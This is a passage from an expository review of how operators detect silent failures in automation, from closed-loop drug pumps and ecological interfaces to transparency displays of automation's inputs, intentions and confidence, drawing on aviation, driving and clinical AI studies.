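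Saturation needs a marker of its own, partly because of a fault called windup. While the pump is stuck at its maximum, the integral term of a PID controller goes on accumulating error. Between minutes 32 and 47, the pressure is on average 7.5 mmHg below target, which adds up to 112.5 mmHg-minutes. Suppose the surgeon then stops the bleeding and a transfusion restores the pressure. If we ignore the controller's other two terms, the pump will stay at full rate until the pressure has been too high for long enough to cancel that sum, for example 11 minutes at 10 mmHg above target. Felippe and colleagues list windup among the recurrent failures of these systems and treat protection against it as essential. (What a controller should do after it saturates is a matter for the section on fallback modes.)

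### When the drug rate misleads

A rising rate is often harmless. If the anaesthetist raises the target from 75 to 79 mmHg, the pump in the example goes from 2 units to 3 and sets off the same 50% warning as the bleed. Deepening the anaesthesia can have a similar effect. A new syringe with the drug at half strength doubles the flow in millilitres an hour without changing the dose, which is a good reason to display the dose. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 units is also 50%, but it uses another 1% of the pump's capacity.

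If the display flags every rise in the infusion rate, staff will learn to ignore it. Marking target changes and other drugs on the same time axis would let the anaesthetist see at a glance why the rate rose. Requiring a minimum loss of margin as well as a percentage rise would remove the trivial cases, though raising either threshold to reduce false alarms would also delay real ones.

False sensor readings are more dangerous because they can lower the drug rate, making the patient seem to need less support. In the example, the slipped pressure transducer reads 7 mmHg too high, so the controller cuts the drug by 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 units, from 2 to 0.25. The screen shows a pressure of 75 mmHg and a patient who hardly needs the drug, but the true pressure is 68. A display of the controller's effort should therefore flag unexplained falls as well as rises.

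Slow sensor drift is worse. Felippe and colleagues warn that it can lead to persistent over- or undertreatment "despite apparently smooth control curves". If the sensor drifted upwards by 1 mmHg a minute while the patient bled at the rate in the example, the displayed pressure and the drug rate would both stay flat. Only a second measurement could reveal the drift. Felippe and colleagues suggest checking a continuous sensor against an occasional arm-cuff reading and calling the clinician if the two differ by more than a set amount.

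The failures of a closed-loop vasopressor system leave different traces when the operator can see pressure and drug rate together:

| What is happening | Displayed pressure | Drug rate |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is slowly bleeding | On target | Climbs |
| The sensor is drifting and reads too low | On target | Climbs |
| The sensor is drifting and reads too high | On target | Falls |
| The pump has reached its limit | Falls | Flat at the maximum |
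| The pump no longer receives commands | Moves away from target | Ordered rate changes, delivered rate does not |
| The controller is reacting to noise or old data | Swings | Swings |

The first two rows look the same but require opposite responses. The bleeding patient needs more support, and the other patient is already getting too much drug.

Researchers also disagree about how a controller should behave when its signal gets worse. Felippe and colleagues want it to switch to smaller, more cautious corrections, which they call graceful degradation. Bainbridge advised against graceful degradation in computers because a gradual decline is hard to notice, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The two positions are compatible if the device alerts the operator that it has become more cautious. Otherwise, Bainbridge's objection still applies, since the operator would see only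 slightly looser control.

### Several controllers on one patient

If a second device also supports the blood pressure, the vasopressor rate is no longer a reliable sign of bleeding. Suppose a closed-loop fluid pump replaces volume as fast as the patient loses it. The pressure and the vasopressor rate both stay flat, and the only sign of the bleed is the amount of fluid the patient has received.

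Controllers can also work against each other. In *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices*, Jafari Ozoumchelooei (2026) simulated one controller that regulated blood pressure with fluid and another that regulated the depth of anaesthesia with propofol, an anaesthetic. Each worked separately. In the same patient, fluid dilutes the propofol, so the propofol controller gives more of it. Propofol widens the blood vessels and lowers the pressure, so the fluid controller gives more fluid. When both ran together, median fluid use was at least 20% higher, and median propofol use at least 75% higher, than when each controller ran alone.

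The results depended heavily on how fast each controller responded. With two fast controllers, blood pressure dropped too low in 2% of simulated cases. With a slow fluid controller and a fast propofol controller, it did in 59%. A fast fluid controller and a slow propofol controller avoided low pressure but let the anaesthesia become too light in 23%. Even with two fast controllers, 18% of cases broke at least one safety limit, including limits on the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels, which neither controller regulated. These figures come from virtual patients and controllers built for the analysis, so they show how the interaction can arise but not how common it would be in a hospital.

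There is little practical experience with running several automated systems together. *Fully automated life support* ran several closed-loop systems at once in healthy pigs and concluded that their interactions need attention, but it did not let clinicians intervene. Aviation has a longer record. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen incidents and accidents. They found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, and that compensating for this misbehaviour can put the aircraft in a state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover.

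Separate devices usually have separate screens, each showing only its own controller's output. To judge how much support a patient is getting, an anaesthetist has to combine the readings for vasopressor, fluid and anaesthetic from three screens. A shared display could plot all three doses and the blood pressure on one time axis, so that a patient who is stable on steady doses looks different from one who is stable only because every dose is rising.

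## Displays that show how the process's variables fit together

When the drug rate is graphed beside the blood pressure, the anaesthetist must still work out how the two should move together and notice when they don't. An ecological interface shows that relation on the screen. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out the method for plants such as nuclear power stations, whose operators cannot see the process and depend on instruments. Control rooms mostly gave each sensor its own indicator, as patient monitors still do. In an earlier paper, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed replacing that arrangement.

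### Faults as broken relations

Operators handle familiar events by habit. Other events are rare, but the designers foresaw them and supplied a procedure or an automatic controller. The rest surprise both operators and designers, and Vicente and Rasmussen regard these as the main cause of life-threatening accidents. Designers have usually chosen what to display by listing possible accidents and working out what an operator would need to know in each, but this method cannot cover accidents that nobody thought of.

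Vicente and Rasmussen start from normal operation instead. When a plant is working, certain relations hold among its variables. For example, water that enters a pipe comes out the other end, and a heater warms the water by an amount that depends on its power and the flow. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, so an operator who can see them all can see the fault, even if nobody predicted it. The display has to show every variable in a relation, because otherwise the operator can't tell whether the relation holds. It also has to show every relation that matters to the plant's goals, because nobody knows in advance which one will break.

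To find these relations, the designer describes the plant at several levels. Vicente and Rasmussen use five for process plants:

- the purposes of the plant
- the flows of mass and energy that serve those purposes
- general functions, such as heating and pumping
- the components and how they are connected
- where the components are and what they look like

Each level is the means of achieving the one above it, so an operator who sees that a purpose may not be met can work down through the levels to find the cause. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to repairing a television. Once the technician knows that the power supply has failed, they need to check only the parts connected to it.

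The designer then draws each relation as a shape that changes when the relation breaks. Shapes help because people perceive faster than they reason, and their reasoning sometimes goes badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged an object's size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers were over ten times as spread out as those made by eye.

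The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen without such a display. Operators judged how much cooling water the reactor had from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. This normally worked, but once the coolant boiled, the level no longer tracked the amount of water, and the operators thought there was plenty. *The Human Factor* describes a display that plots the boiling properties of water as a bell-shaped curve and adds the plant's own state, taken from temperature and pressure sensors, so operators can see the coolant approach boiling without consulting a table. Professional nuclear operators who tried the display did better with it than with conventional instruments.

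### A leaking tank

Suppose a tank has a base of 2 square metres, and a pump draws 10 litres of water a minute out of it. An automatic controller keeps the level steady by adjusting a valve on the inflow. One litre spread over one square metre is one millimetre deep, so

change in level (mm per minute) = (inflow − outflow) ÷ 2

with the flows in litres a minute. The display draws the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as another bar below it, and joins their right-hand ends with a line. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical. If more water is coming in than going out, the line leans, and the level should be rising. A second line leans according to how fast the level is actually changing. While all the water is accounted for, the two lines lie on top of each other.

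Now the tank starts to leak 2 litres a minute. Without the controller, the level would fall by 1 mm a minute. With it, the valve opens until the inflow is 12 litres a minute, and the level stays where it was. This masks the leak, as in the case of the bleeding patient. But on the display, one line now leans because 12 litres are coming in and 10 are going out, while the other is vertical because the level is steady. The controller cannot remove this mismatch, so an operator can see signs of the leak even though the level hasn't changed.

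| What is happening | Inflow reading | Outflow reading | Level should change by | Level changes by | Inflow valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Usual position |
| Leak, controller off | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 | Usual position |
| Leak, controller on | 12 | 10 | +1 | 0 | Further open |
| Inflow meter reads 2 too high | 12 | 10 | +1 | 0 | Usual position |
| Controller wrongly opens the valve | 12 | 10 | +1 | +1 | Further open |

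In the last row, the controller has failed. The two lines agree because the water still follows the law, but the level is moving away from its target, so the operator knows to look for the fault in the controller rather than the tank.

A leak and a faulty inflow meter produce identical flow and level readings. The operator can tell them apart by comparing the flow reading with how far the valve is open. In a leak, the valve has opened further to let more water in, whereas with a faulty meter it has not moved. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore want the display to show the whole set of relations between the variables. One broken relation can show that something is wrong, but the operator often needs a second relation to find out what.

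A computer that can draw both lines can also measure the gap between them and sound an alarm. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that control engineers build such systems, but leave detection and diagnosis to the operator. Designers can use both the alarm and the display. A leaning line does not flash, so an operator who rarely looks at the tank display will miss it. The alarm would help the operator notice the problem, and the display would help with finding the cause.

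### Experiments with simulated plants

Most of the early evidence comes from DURESS, a computer simulation in which the operator has to fill and heat two water reservoirs. Vicente and Rasmussen report a first experiment that compared two displays. One showed only the component settings and the operator's target values, while the other added the flows of mass and energy. Participants watched the system for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled its final state and said whether it was working normally. They had no training in finding faults and no feedback on their answers.

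People with theoretical knowledge of such systems diagnosed faults better with the fuller display, while novices gained little. Participants who remembered the flows well also diagnosed well, but memory for component settings made no significant difference. Participants were reasoning about an unfamiliar system and knew they were looking for something odd, so the experiment cannot show whether a busy operator would notice a fault unprompted.

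*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a longer test, in which people ran a later version of DURESS over six months. They started it up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. One group used an ecological interface and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Individuals differed widely, but overall the ecological group detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner. Because participants practiced for six months, the benefit is unlikely to have come only from the interface's novelty.

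DURESS is much simpler than a real plant. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays in a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. After about seven hours of training, six licensed crews from an identical plant used three kinds of display: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some graphics and small trend graphs, and an ecological one. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results are for the turbine operators.

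Each crew went through six scenarios. The operators could resolve three of them by following plant procedures, but had to work out their own solutions to the other three. A plant expert gave the operators points for taking the right actions in the 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm and in the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the three displays gave much the same results, and averaged over all situations they did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). The effect of display type varied significantly with the situation (p = 0.02), and this interaction accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. In a separate analysis from the same research programme, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found that the ecological displays also improved situation awareness in scenarios the plant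 was not designed for, but not where operators had procedures to follow.

A benefit before the first alarm is about the most useful kind, because the operator then has only the display to go on. But each crew met each combination of display and scenario type only once, so each average comes from six observations. The points also combined speed, errors and choice of strategy, so they can't be converted into minutes gained. Theory predicted that the ecological displays would also help after the alarm, while operators were solving the problem, but the displays gave no benefit then.

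In both the DURESS and nuclear simulator experiments, participants had to notice faults in the process. Like the stuck valves in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, these faults count as automation failures in the broad sense. Neither set of experiments tested whether people notice when a controller gives wrong commands, though the last row of the tank table suggests that this kind of display could help them do so.

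### When sensors are missing or wrong

An ecological interface needs more measurements than a conventional one. If the tank has no meter on its outflow, the designer can calculate the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. The display then looks complete, but it cannot reveal a leak, because the calculation assumes that the water balances. With the controller on and 2 litres a minute leaking away, the calculated outflow is 12 litres a minute and the two lines coincide, just as they would without a leak.

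*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) compared an ecological interface with a plain diagram showing the measured numbers, using a simulated pasteurising plant. The ecological interface helped people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors measured the flows and balances. When the computer calculated these from measurements elsewhere in the plant, people using the ecological interface still detected faults and reasoned about them well, but their diagnoses were less accurate than those of people using the diagram. Neither interface was better when results were averaged over all conditions.

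People may also trust a picture to be complete. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated how likely different faults were from a diagram that left some of them out. People, including technical experts, largely ignored the missing faults. In a similar study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. An ecological interface with gaps in its instrumentation could mislead operators in the same way, so the designer should mark calculated values as calculated.

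Noise is a milder problem. If each flow meter in the example is accurate to 2%, the two readings can differ by 0.4 litres a minute when nothing is leaking, and the operator can't distinguish a smaller leak from meter error. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some sensors in another version of DURESS. At every level of noise, people with the ecological interface reached their targets faster than people with a conventional one, and the process swung around the target less often and for shorter periods. This is good evidence that noise doesn't make the display unusable. It doesn't show that people can still pick out a fault among noisy readings, because the researchers measured only how well people controlled the process.

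Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, directly tested the detection of a sensor failure in an air traffic control simulation. Participants had a diagram showing which speeds and headings would bring a chosen aircraft too close to another. Each nearby aircraft blocked out a wedge of the diagram. The automation used the diagram to recommend course changes, and carried out each recommendation after 30 seconds unless the participant had accepted or rejected it. The diagram relied on positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the main traffic picture came from radar. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position wrong by 7.5 nautical miles, which made three of the four recommendations unsafe.

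All 16 participants, students and researchers, had the diagram. Half of them could also point at an aircraft to highlight its wedge, or click on a wedge to see which aircraft was causing it. This group identified the faulty aircraft significantly more often, in both orderly (p = 0.027) and disorderly traffic (p = 0.022). According to their comments, people in both groups could tell that something was wrong, but those without the pointing and clicking features had more trouble working out which aircraft was responsible.

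Here the participants did supervise automation that gave wrong advice because of bad data, the kind of failure a slipped pressure transducer causes. The results for their actions are less encouraging, because the group with the links did not reject significantly more of the unsafe recommendations, and people in both groups often accepted them. The instructions told everyone to check the recommendations against the radar, and failures were frequent, so an operator who has seen months of good advice would probably do worse. Some participants who met a failure early became reluctant to accept even correct advice.

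The display worked because there were two independent measurements of the same position and participants could see which parts of the two pictures corresponded. Without the radar, the false position would have looked as plausible as a true one.

### Drawing a patient's circulation

In *Ecological Interface Design*, a review of more than thirty years of research, Bennett and Flach (2019) conclude that these interfaces have been remarkably successful where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Medicine is harder, although blood obeys physical laws too. Sanderson (2006) points out in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays* that clinicians have few sensors and that physiologists' models are incomplete, especially for an individual patient. The body also has its own control loops. When it loses blood, it narrows its blood vessels and speeds up the heart, which can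 mask the bleed even before a pump does.

Still, one relation is simple enough to draw. Leaving aside the small pressure in the veins,

mean blood pressure = blood flow from the heart × resistance of the blood vessels

A display could draw blood pressure as the area of a rectangle, with blood flow as the width and resistance as the height. Suppose a patient has a flow of 5 litres a minute and a resistance of 15 units, giving a pressure of 75 mmHg. The patient bleeds and the flow drops to 3.75 litres a minute. The vasopressor pump narrows the vessels until the resistance is 20, which brings the pressure back to 75. The rectangle has the same area but is now taller and narrower, so the anaesthetist can see that the pump is compensating for something.

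The rectangle needs a measurement of blood flow, which many patients don't have. It also has the same weakness as the tank without an outflow meter. Monitors calculate resistance from pressure and flow instead of measuring it, so the area always matches the displayed pressure. If the transducer slips and reads too high, the calculated resistance rises too, and the rectangle looks normal. The error stays hidden until someone checks the pressure with an arm cuff.

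Researchers have tried out a variety of clinical displays that combine measurements into shapes or show where a drug level is heading. Sanderson and Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, describe these comparisons with conventional displays:

| Display | What clinicians had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
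| Heart and blood-pressure readings as egg-like shapes in a three-dimensional scene | Recognise changes in the patient | Faster in two of four scenarios, better situation awareness in one of four |
| A diagram of pressure and volume in the heart | Bring the circulation back to normal | Slower, but more likely to succeed |
| Predicted levels of injected anaesthetic drugs | Reach and hold a target level | Faster, closer to target, lower workload |
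| Predicted level of an inhaled anaesthetic | Adjust the dose | Earlier changes, but no steadier |
| Vital signs as a hexagon or as sliding markers | Report which vital sign had changed, and in which direction | Faster and more accurate than with numbers alone |

In all of these studies, clinicians had to notice a change in the patient or control a drug themselves. None tested whether they would notice that a closed-loop device had failed. The skills overlap, since a failed pump eventually affects the patient, but a display that helps with those tasks can be useless for detecting a device failure if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the pump.

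Andrade and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of clinicians using new patient monitors. Detection or response was faster in twelve, and treatment was more accurate or efficient in ten. The reviewers warn that poor methods weaken some of these results. In the hexagon study, for instance, 13 trainee anaesthetists each used all the displays. Its report does not explain how the researchers randomised the order, so practice on one display may have helped with the next.

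One commercial anaesthesia machine showed six vital signs as the corners of a hexagon, which was regular when all six were normal and lopsided when one changed. The manufacturer dropped the display from the next model because very few customers used it. Andrade and colleagues mention two likely reasons for the low use. Clinicians are wary of replacing a monitor they know when lives depend on it. The design also scaled all six measurements to the same length to make the hexagon regular, so some large changes could be harder to see than others.

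A further problem with using the hexagon to supervise a pump is that it looks regular whenever each vital sign is normal, even if the vital signs don't fit together. While the pump is masking a bleed, for example, the blood-pressure corner stays in its normal position. Sanderson reserves "ecological" for displays based on an analysis of how the whole system works, and calls the others "configural graphics", meaning graphics that combine several values into one shape.

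The Visual Patient Avatar, from researchers at the University Hospital Zurich, also combines values without showing how they depend on each other. It shows the vital signs as an animated figure of the patient, whose skin changes colour when blood oxygen is low and whose eyes open when the anaesthesia is too light. Experiments on it typically give anaesthetists a few seconds to look at a monitor and then ask what state the vital signs were in. This tests how well they notice the patient's condition at a glance, which matters in a busy operating theatre, but not whether they notice an automation failure. If the pump's pressure sensor reads too high and the avatar uses the same sensor, the figure will look healthy while the patient's real pressure is low.

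A display for supervising an infusion pump has to include data from the pump. Andrade and colleagues describe a display by Michels and colleagues that combined about 30 measurements from the patient monitor, the ventilator and the infusion pumps. It arranged them from left to right in the order that gases and drugs pass through the body, with breathing on the left, the heart and circulation next, and drugs and fluids on the right. An anaesthetist using it would see the vasopressor rate and the blood pressure together. In 2000 the anaesthetist Matt Weinger, whom Sanderson quotes, predicted that ecological interfaces would make it easier to use closed-loop control of intravenous drugs. Six years later, Sanderson found that the displays researchers had built were for clinicians who controlled the drugs themselves, though she thought such displays could also help an anaesthetist decide when to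 take over from an automatic controller.

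## Displays that show what the automation perceives, intends and is unsure of

A display of the circulation helps an anaesthetist judge the patient, but to judge the vasopressor pump's controller, the anaesthetist also needs to see which measurements it is using, what dose it will give next and how likely it is to be wrong. Showing this information makes the automation transparent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes transparency as showing people what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

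Engineers also use "transparency" to mean the opposite, automation that the operator doesn't notice. Someone working a robot arm from a distance wants to feel that they are handling the object themselves, so the automation in between should go unnoticed. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing-through" transparency, whereas human factors researchers usually mean "seeing into" the automation. Invisible automation frees the operator's attention, which is fine if the automation is fail-safe. MCAS, the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was not fail-safe, yet emails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately made it work unnoticed. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the case a "catastrophic failure of automation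 transparency".

A transparent display can show three kinds of information:

- inputs, which are the data the automation uses and what it has worked out from them
- intentions, which are its target and its next actions
- confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely it is to be right

Each kind exposes different failures. A pump with all three displays would show roughly this:

| Silent failure | Inputs | Intentions | Confidence |
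|---|---|---|---|
| The signal drops out and the controller keeps using the last reading | A reading that gets older | No change in dose | Falls, if the device tracks the reading's age |
| The pressure sensor slips and reads too high | A plausible pressure | A lower dose | High |
| The controller is working towards the wrong target | The correct pressure | The wrong target | High |
| The drug leaks from a loose connection | The correct pressure | A higher and higher dose | High |
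| The finger cuff gives a noisy signal | A jumpy trace | A dose that keeps changing | Low |

The slipped sensor is the hardest to catch, because all three displays fit a patient who simply needs less drug.

### Showing what the automation is working from

A display can show the raw input data, so that the operator can check the automation's decision. It can also show how the automation has interpreted the data, so that the operator can compare that interpretation with the outside world.

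Experiments in air traffic control tested the use of raw data. A conflict resolution aid recommends a manoeuvre when two aircraft are due to come too close, and the controller accepts or rejects it. Controllers see aircraft from above on a radar map, although conflicts often involve aircraft that are climbing or descending. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) paired such an aid with a display that shows the traffic from the side, so that controllers can see the aircraft's heights.

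According to Wickens, a co-author, participants first managed several blocks of traffic with perfect advice from the aid. The aid then failed by recommending a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that resolved the conflict between two aircraft but sent one of them towards a third. Wickens pools two experiments with 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience. Half had the vertical display.

While the aid worked, it improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with manual work. Performance dropped when the aid first failed, and Trapsilawati and colleagues report that the vertical display offset the drop by 30%. This could mean 30% of the loss or 30 percentage points. Wickens calls the reduction large, which fits percentage points better. Participants with the display also did better on questions about the airspace, such as a flight's relative altitude.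 An earlier conference paper, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017), found benefits for both novices and professional controllers.

Wickens had hoped to avoid the lumberjack effect while keeping the full benefit of the automation. The vertical display reduced the harm to performance when the automation failed, and it slightly improved routine performance.

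The display could expose this failure because the aid had made a bad decision from accurate data, and the screen showed the third aircraft at its correct altitude. If that aircraft had been transmitting a false altitude, the aid and the display would both have been wrong in the same way. The participants also had to accept or reject each recommendation, which gave them a reason to look. A vasopressor pump acts without its operator's approval, so the operator has no such prompt.

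### Showing what the automation will do next

If a display shows what the automation plans to do, the operator can object before it acts. A dose change takes three to five minutes to affect the pressure, so if the pump's screen showed each change a minute ahead, the anaesthetist could spot a wrong one four to six minutes before it had any effect.

Showing the automation's plan is most useful when the operator knows what the plan should be. An anaesthetist who set a target of 75 mmHg will see that something is wrong if the screen shows a target of 57. But a plan based on wrong data can look sensible. What the pump will do also depends on its mode, which the next section covers.

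Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays of inputs and intentions, separately and together, in a driving simulator. The simulated car steered and braked by itself, but the driver was responsible for watching the road. The 48 drivers had one of four interfaces, which the simulator drew over the view ahead:

- nothing
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs
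- a green line showing the car's path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping
- both the boxes and the line

Half of the drivers drove by day and half by night, so there were only six drivers for each combination of interface and lighting. Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in view from the start, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked vehicle in front of a pedestrian. The car sounded no alarm. The only clues on the display were a missing box, a green line that ran through the hazard, or both.

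After each failure, drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car. Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and went up to 7, while trust scores averaged 46 and went up to 91.

| Interface, compared with none | Awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | No significant change |
| Planned path | No significant change | +15.5 |
| Boxes and path | No significant change | +20.8 |

Drivers with both displays rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers with boxes alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display was too cluttered. Even so, it was no worse than having no display, and in a second analysis all three interfaces raised awareness.

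Showing the planned path made drivers trust the car more, although every driver had just seen it fail repeatedly. Greater trust helps if people are ignoring good automation, but it's a doubtful benefit in a display meant to reveal failures.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. The interface had no significant direct effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2) or on how early. Road conditions mattered much more. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start, and about 0.6 seconds earlier by day than by night.

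Wang and colleagues argue that the interfaces helped indirectly, by raising awareness. Their statistical model multiplies the effect of an interface on awareness by the strength of the link between awareness and taking over. For the boxes, on the model's own scale, this is

0.84 × 0.51 = 0.43

All three interfaces had a significant indirect effect on whether drivers took over, but only the boxes had a significant indirect effect on how early they did.

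A weakness of this argument is that drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they knew how it had turned out. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably report more awareness than a driver who has just hit one. If so, taking over raised the awareness ratings, and the model reverses cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

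The lack of a direct effect is weak evidence too. By the researchers' own calculation, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the interface. Drivers had also practised with one silent failure beforehand and then met six more, so none of the measured failures was truly a first. (The paper also contradicts itself about driving at night. In its results, awareness is 0.25 points lower than by day, but its discussion describes awareness as higher and builds a "night-time vigilance effect" on that.)

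A missing box also exposes the failure only to a driver who has already seen the pedestrian and then notices that the car hasn't detected them. In the SEEV model of attention, the missing box has no salience, because nothing on the display flashes or changes. A green line running through a pedestrian is easier to see, but it too depends on the driver's own view of the road. Neither display can reveal that the car has failed to allow for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked vehicle.

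### Showing how sure the automation is

Many automated systems can estimate how likely they are to be right. An operator can use this estimate to decide which outputs to check, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system really is right. For every level of confidence *p*,

P(correct, given a stated confidence of *p*) = *p*

When a calibrated system reports 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. To be useful to the operator, its confidence must also be lower when it is more likely to be wrong. An aid that is right in 75% of cases and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its operator can't use that number to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

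McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft during 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its confidence level at each moment.

Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, many of them disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, so they rejected advice that was sometimes correct.

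This habit can do harm, as a simple example shows. Suppose an aid recommends one of two plans in each of 100 cases. It reports high confidence in 50 cases and is right in 45 of them. It reports low confidence in the other 50 and is right in 30 of them. The operator always accepts high-confidence advice.

| What the operator does with low-confidence advice | Right choices out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 45 + 30 = 75 |
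| Rejects all of it | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| Works out the answer independently, and is right 80% of the time | 45 + 40 = 85 |

Low-confidence advice is still right more often than not, so rejecting all of it is worse than ignoring the confidence display. The display helps only if the operator has the time and information to do better than the aid. Even then, the operator will accept the five wrong recommendations that were shown with high confidence.

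Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, it also displayed whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right, took longer and found the work harder. Overall, none of the results differed between students who received confidence information and those who did not.

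The researchers had thought that low confidence might make people look harder at the aid's reasoning, which was on the screen in half of the missions, but they found no sign of this. In a study they cite, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and also found no benefit from telling them how sure an aid was.

The pilots may have gained more because they could see whether their first response to the ice worked and, if it didn't, still had time to try another. The students made only one choice per mission. An anaesthetist is more like the pilots, because the pressure responds to each change of dose and gives some evidence about whether the change was right.

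### When the automation is confidently wrong

A confidence display is useless when the system is wrong but reports high confidence. If the pressure sensor slips, it still sends a strong, clean signal, so a controller that judges its confidence by signal quality will report no problem. The confidence estimate and the measurement are both wrong because they come from the same sensor.

A well-calibrated confidence display can still reassure operators during a failure. Suppose a pump reports 99.8% confidence in every operation and fails silently in one out of 500. Its confidence matches its success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it still reports 99.8% during the failure. A more reliable pump can report even higher confidence and stay calibrated, which makes its display more reassuring when it does fail.

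A system can't report low confidence in something it hasn't detected. Wang and colleagues left confidence figures off the boxes in their driving display to avoid overloading drivers. Even if they had included the figures, a pedestrian the car missed would have had no box and therefore no figure.

A designer can reduce the problem by basing the confidence estimate partly on an independent measurement, such as the occasional arm-cuff reading. The display should also make clear what the confidence refers to. "Signal good" means the pump is receiving a clear signal, but a busy anaesthetist could easily think it means the pressure and dose are right.

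### Explaining clinical AI

Clinical AI often advises instead of acting, so a clinician has at least one chance to catch an error. Some systems explain their advice by showing which data most influenced it. In principle, this display of inputs could reveal that the system is relying on the wrong thing.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to decide from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's sudden breathing failure. An AI model gave its own assessment and, for some clinicians, highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. In some cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

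| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the normal model did good, and explanations hardly reduced that harm. The difference between the last two rows was not significant. To learn from a highlighted X-ray, a clinician has to know where the highlighting should be, which takes much the same work as making the diagnosis without help. A bias towards one diagnosis in old patients is also hard to spot from a single case, because some old patients do have pneumonia.

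These models are old now, and the clinicians were reading written cases without the pressure of a ward. But more accurate models don't remove the difficulty, because their users get less practice at recognising an explanation that doesn't fit.

Clinicians often ask for something simpler than the model's reasoning. In *Be Really Careful about That*, researchers interviewed 15 experienced doctors and nurses about mock-up displays of a score that predicts whether a hospital patient is about to get worse. Some gave low priority to how the computer had calculated the score and wanted to see which way it was moving and how old its data were. One suggested turning laboratory results grey after 24 hours. Another said clinicians need to know a patient's blood pressure 15 and 30 minutes after giving intravenous fluid, and doubted that the score would take this into account.

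The clinicians also wanted the score next to facts about the patient. One gave the example of a patient with a heart rate of 84, which looks normal. If the patient's haemoglobin has fallen from 9 to 6 since yesterday, the heart should be beating faster to make up for the lost blood, so a rate of 84 is worrying. A display that showed only the heart rate as an input would hide the problem.

Interviews show what clinicians think they would use, but the study did not test whether the displays helped anyone catch a wrong score. The requests are still sensible, because outdated data and data that miss a recent treatment are common causes of wrong advice, and a clinician can check for both without understanding the model.

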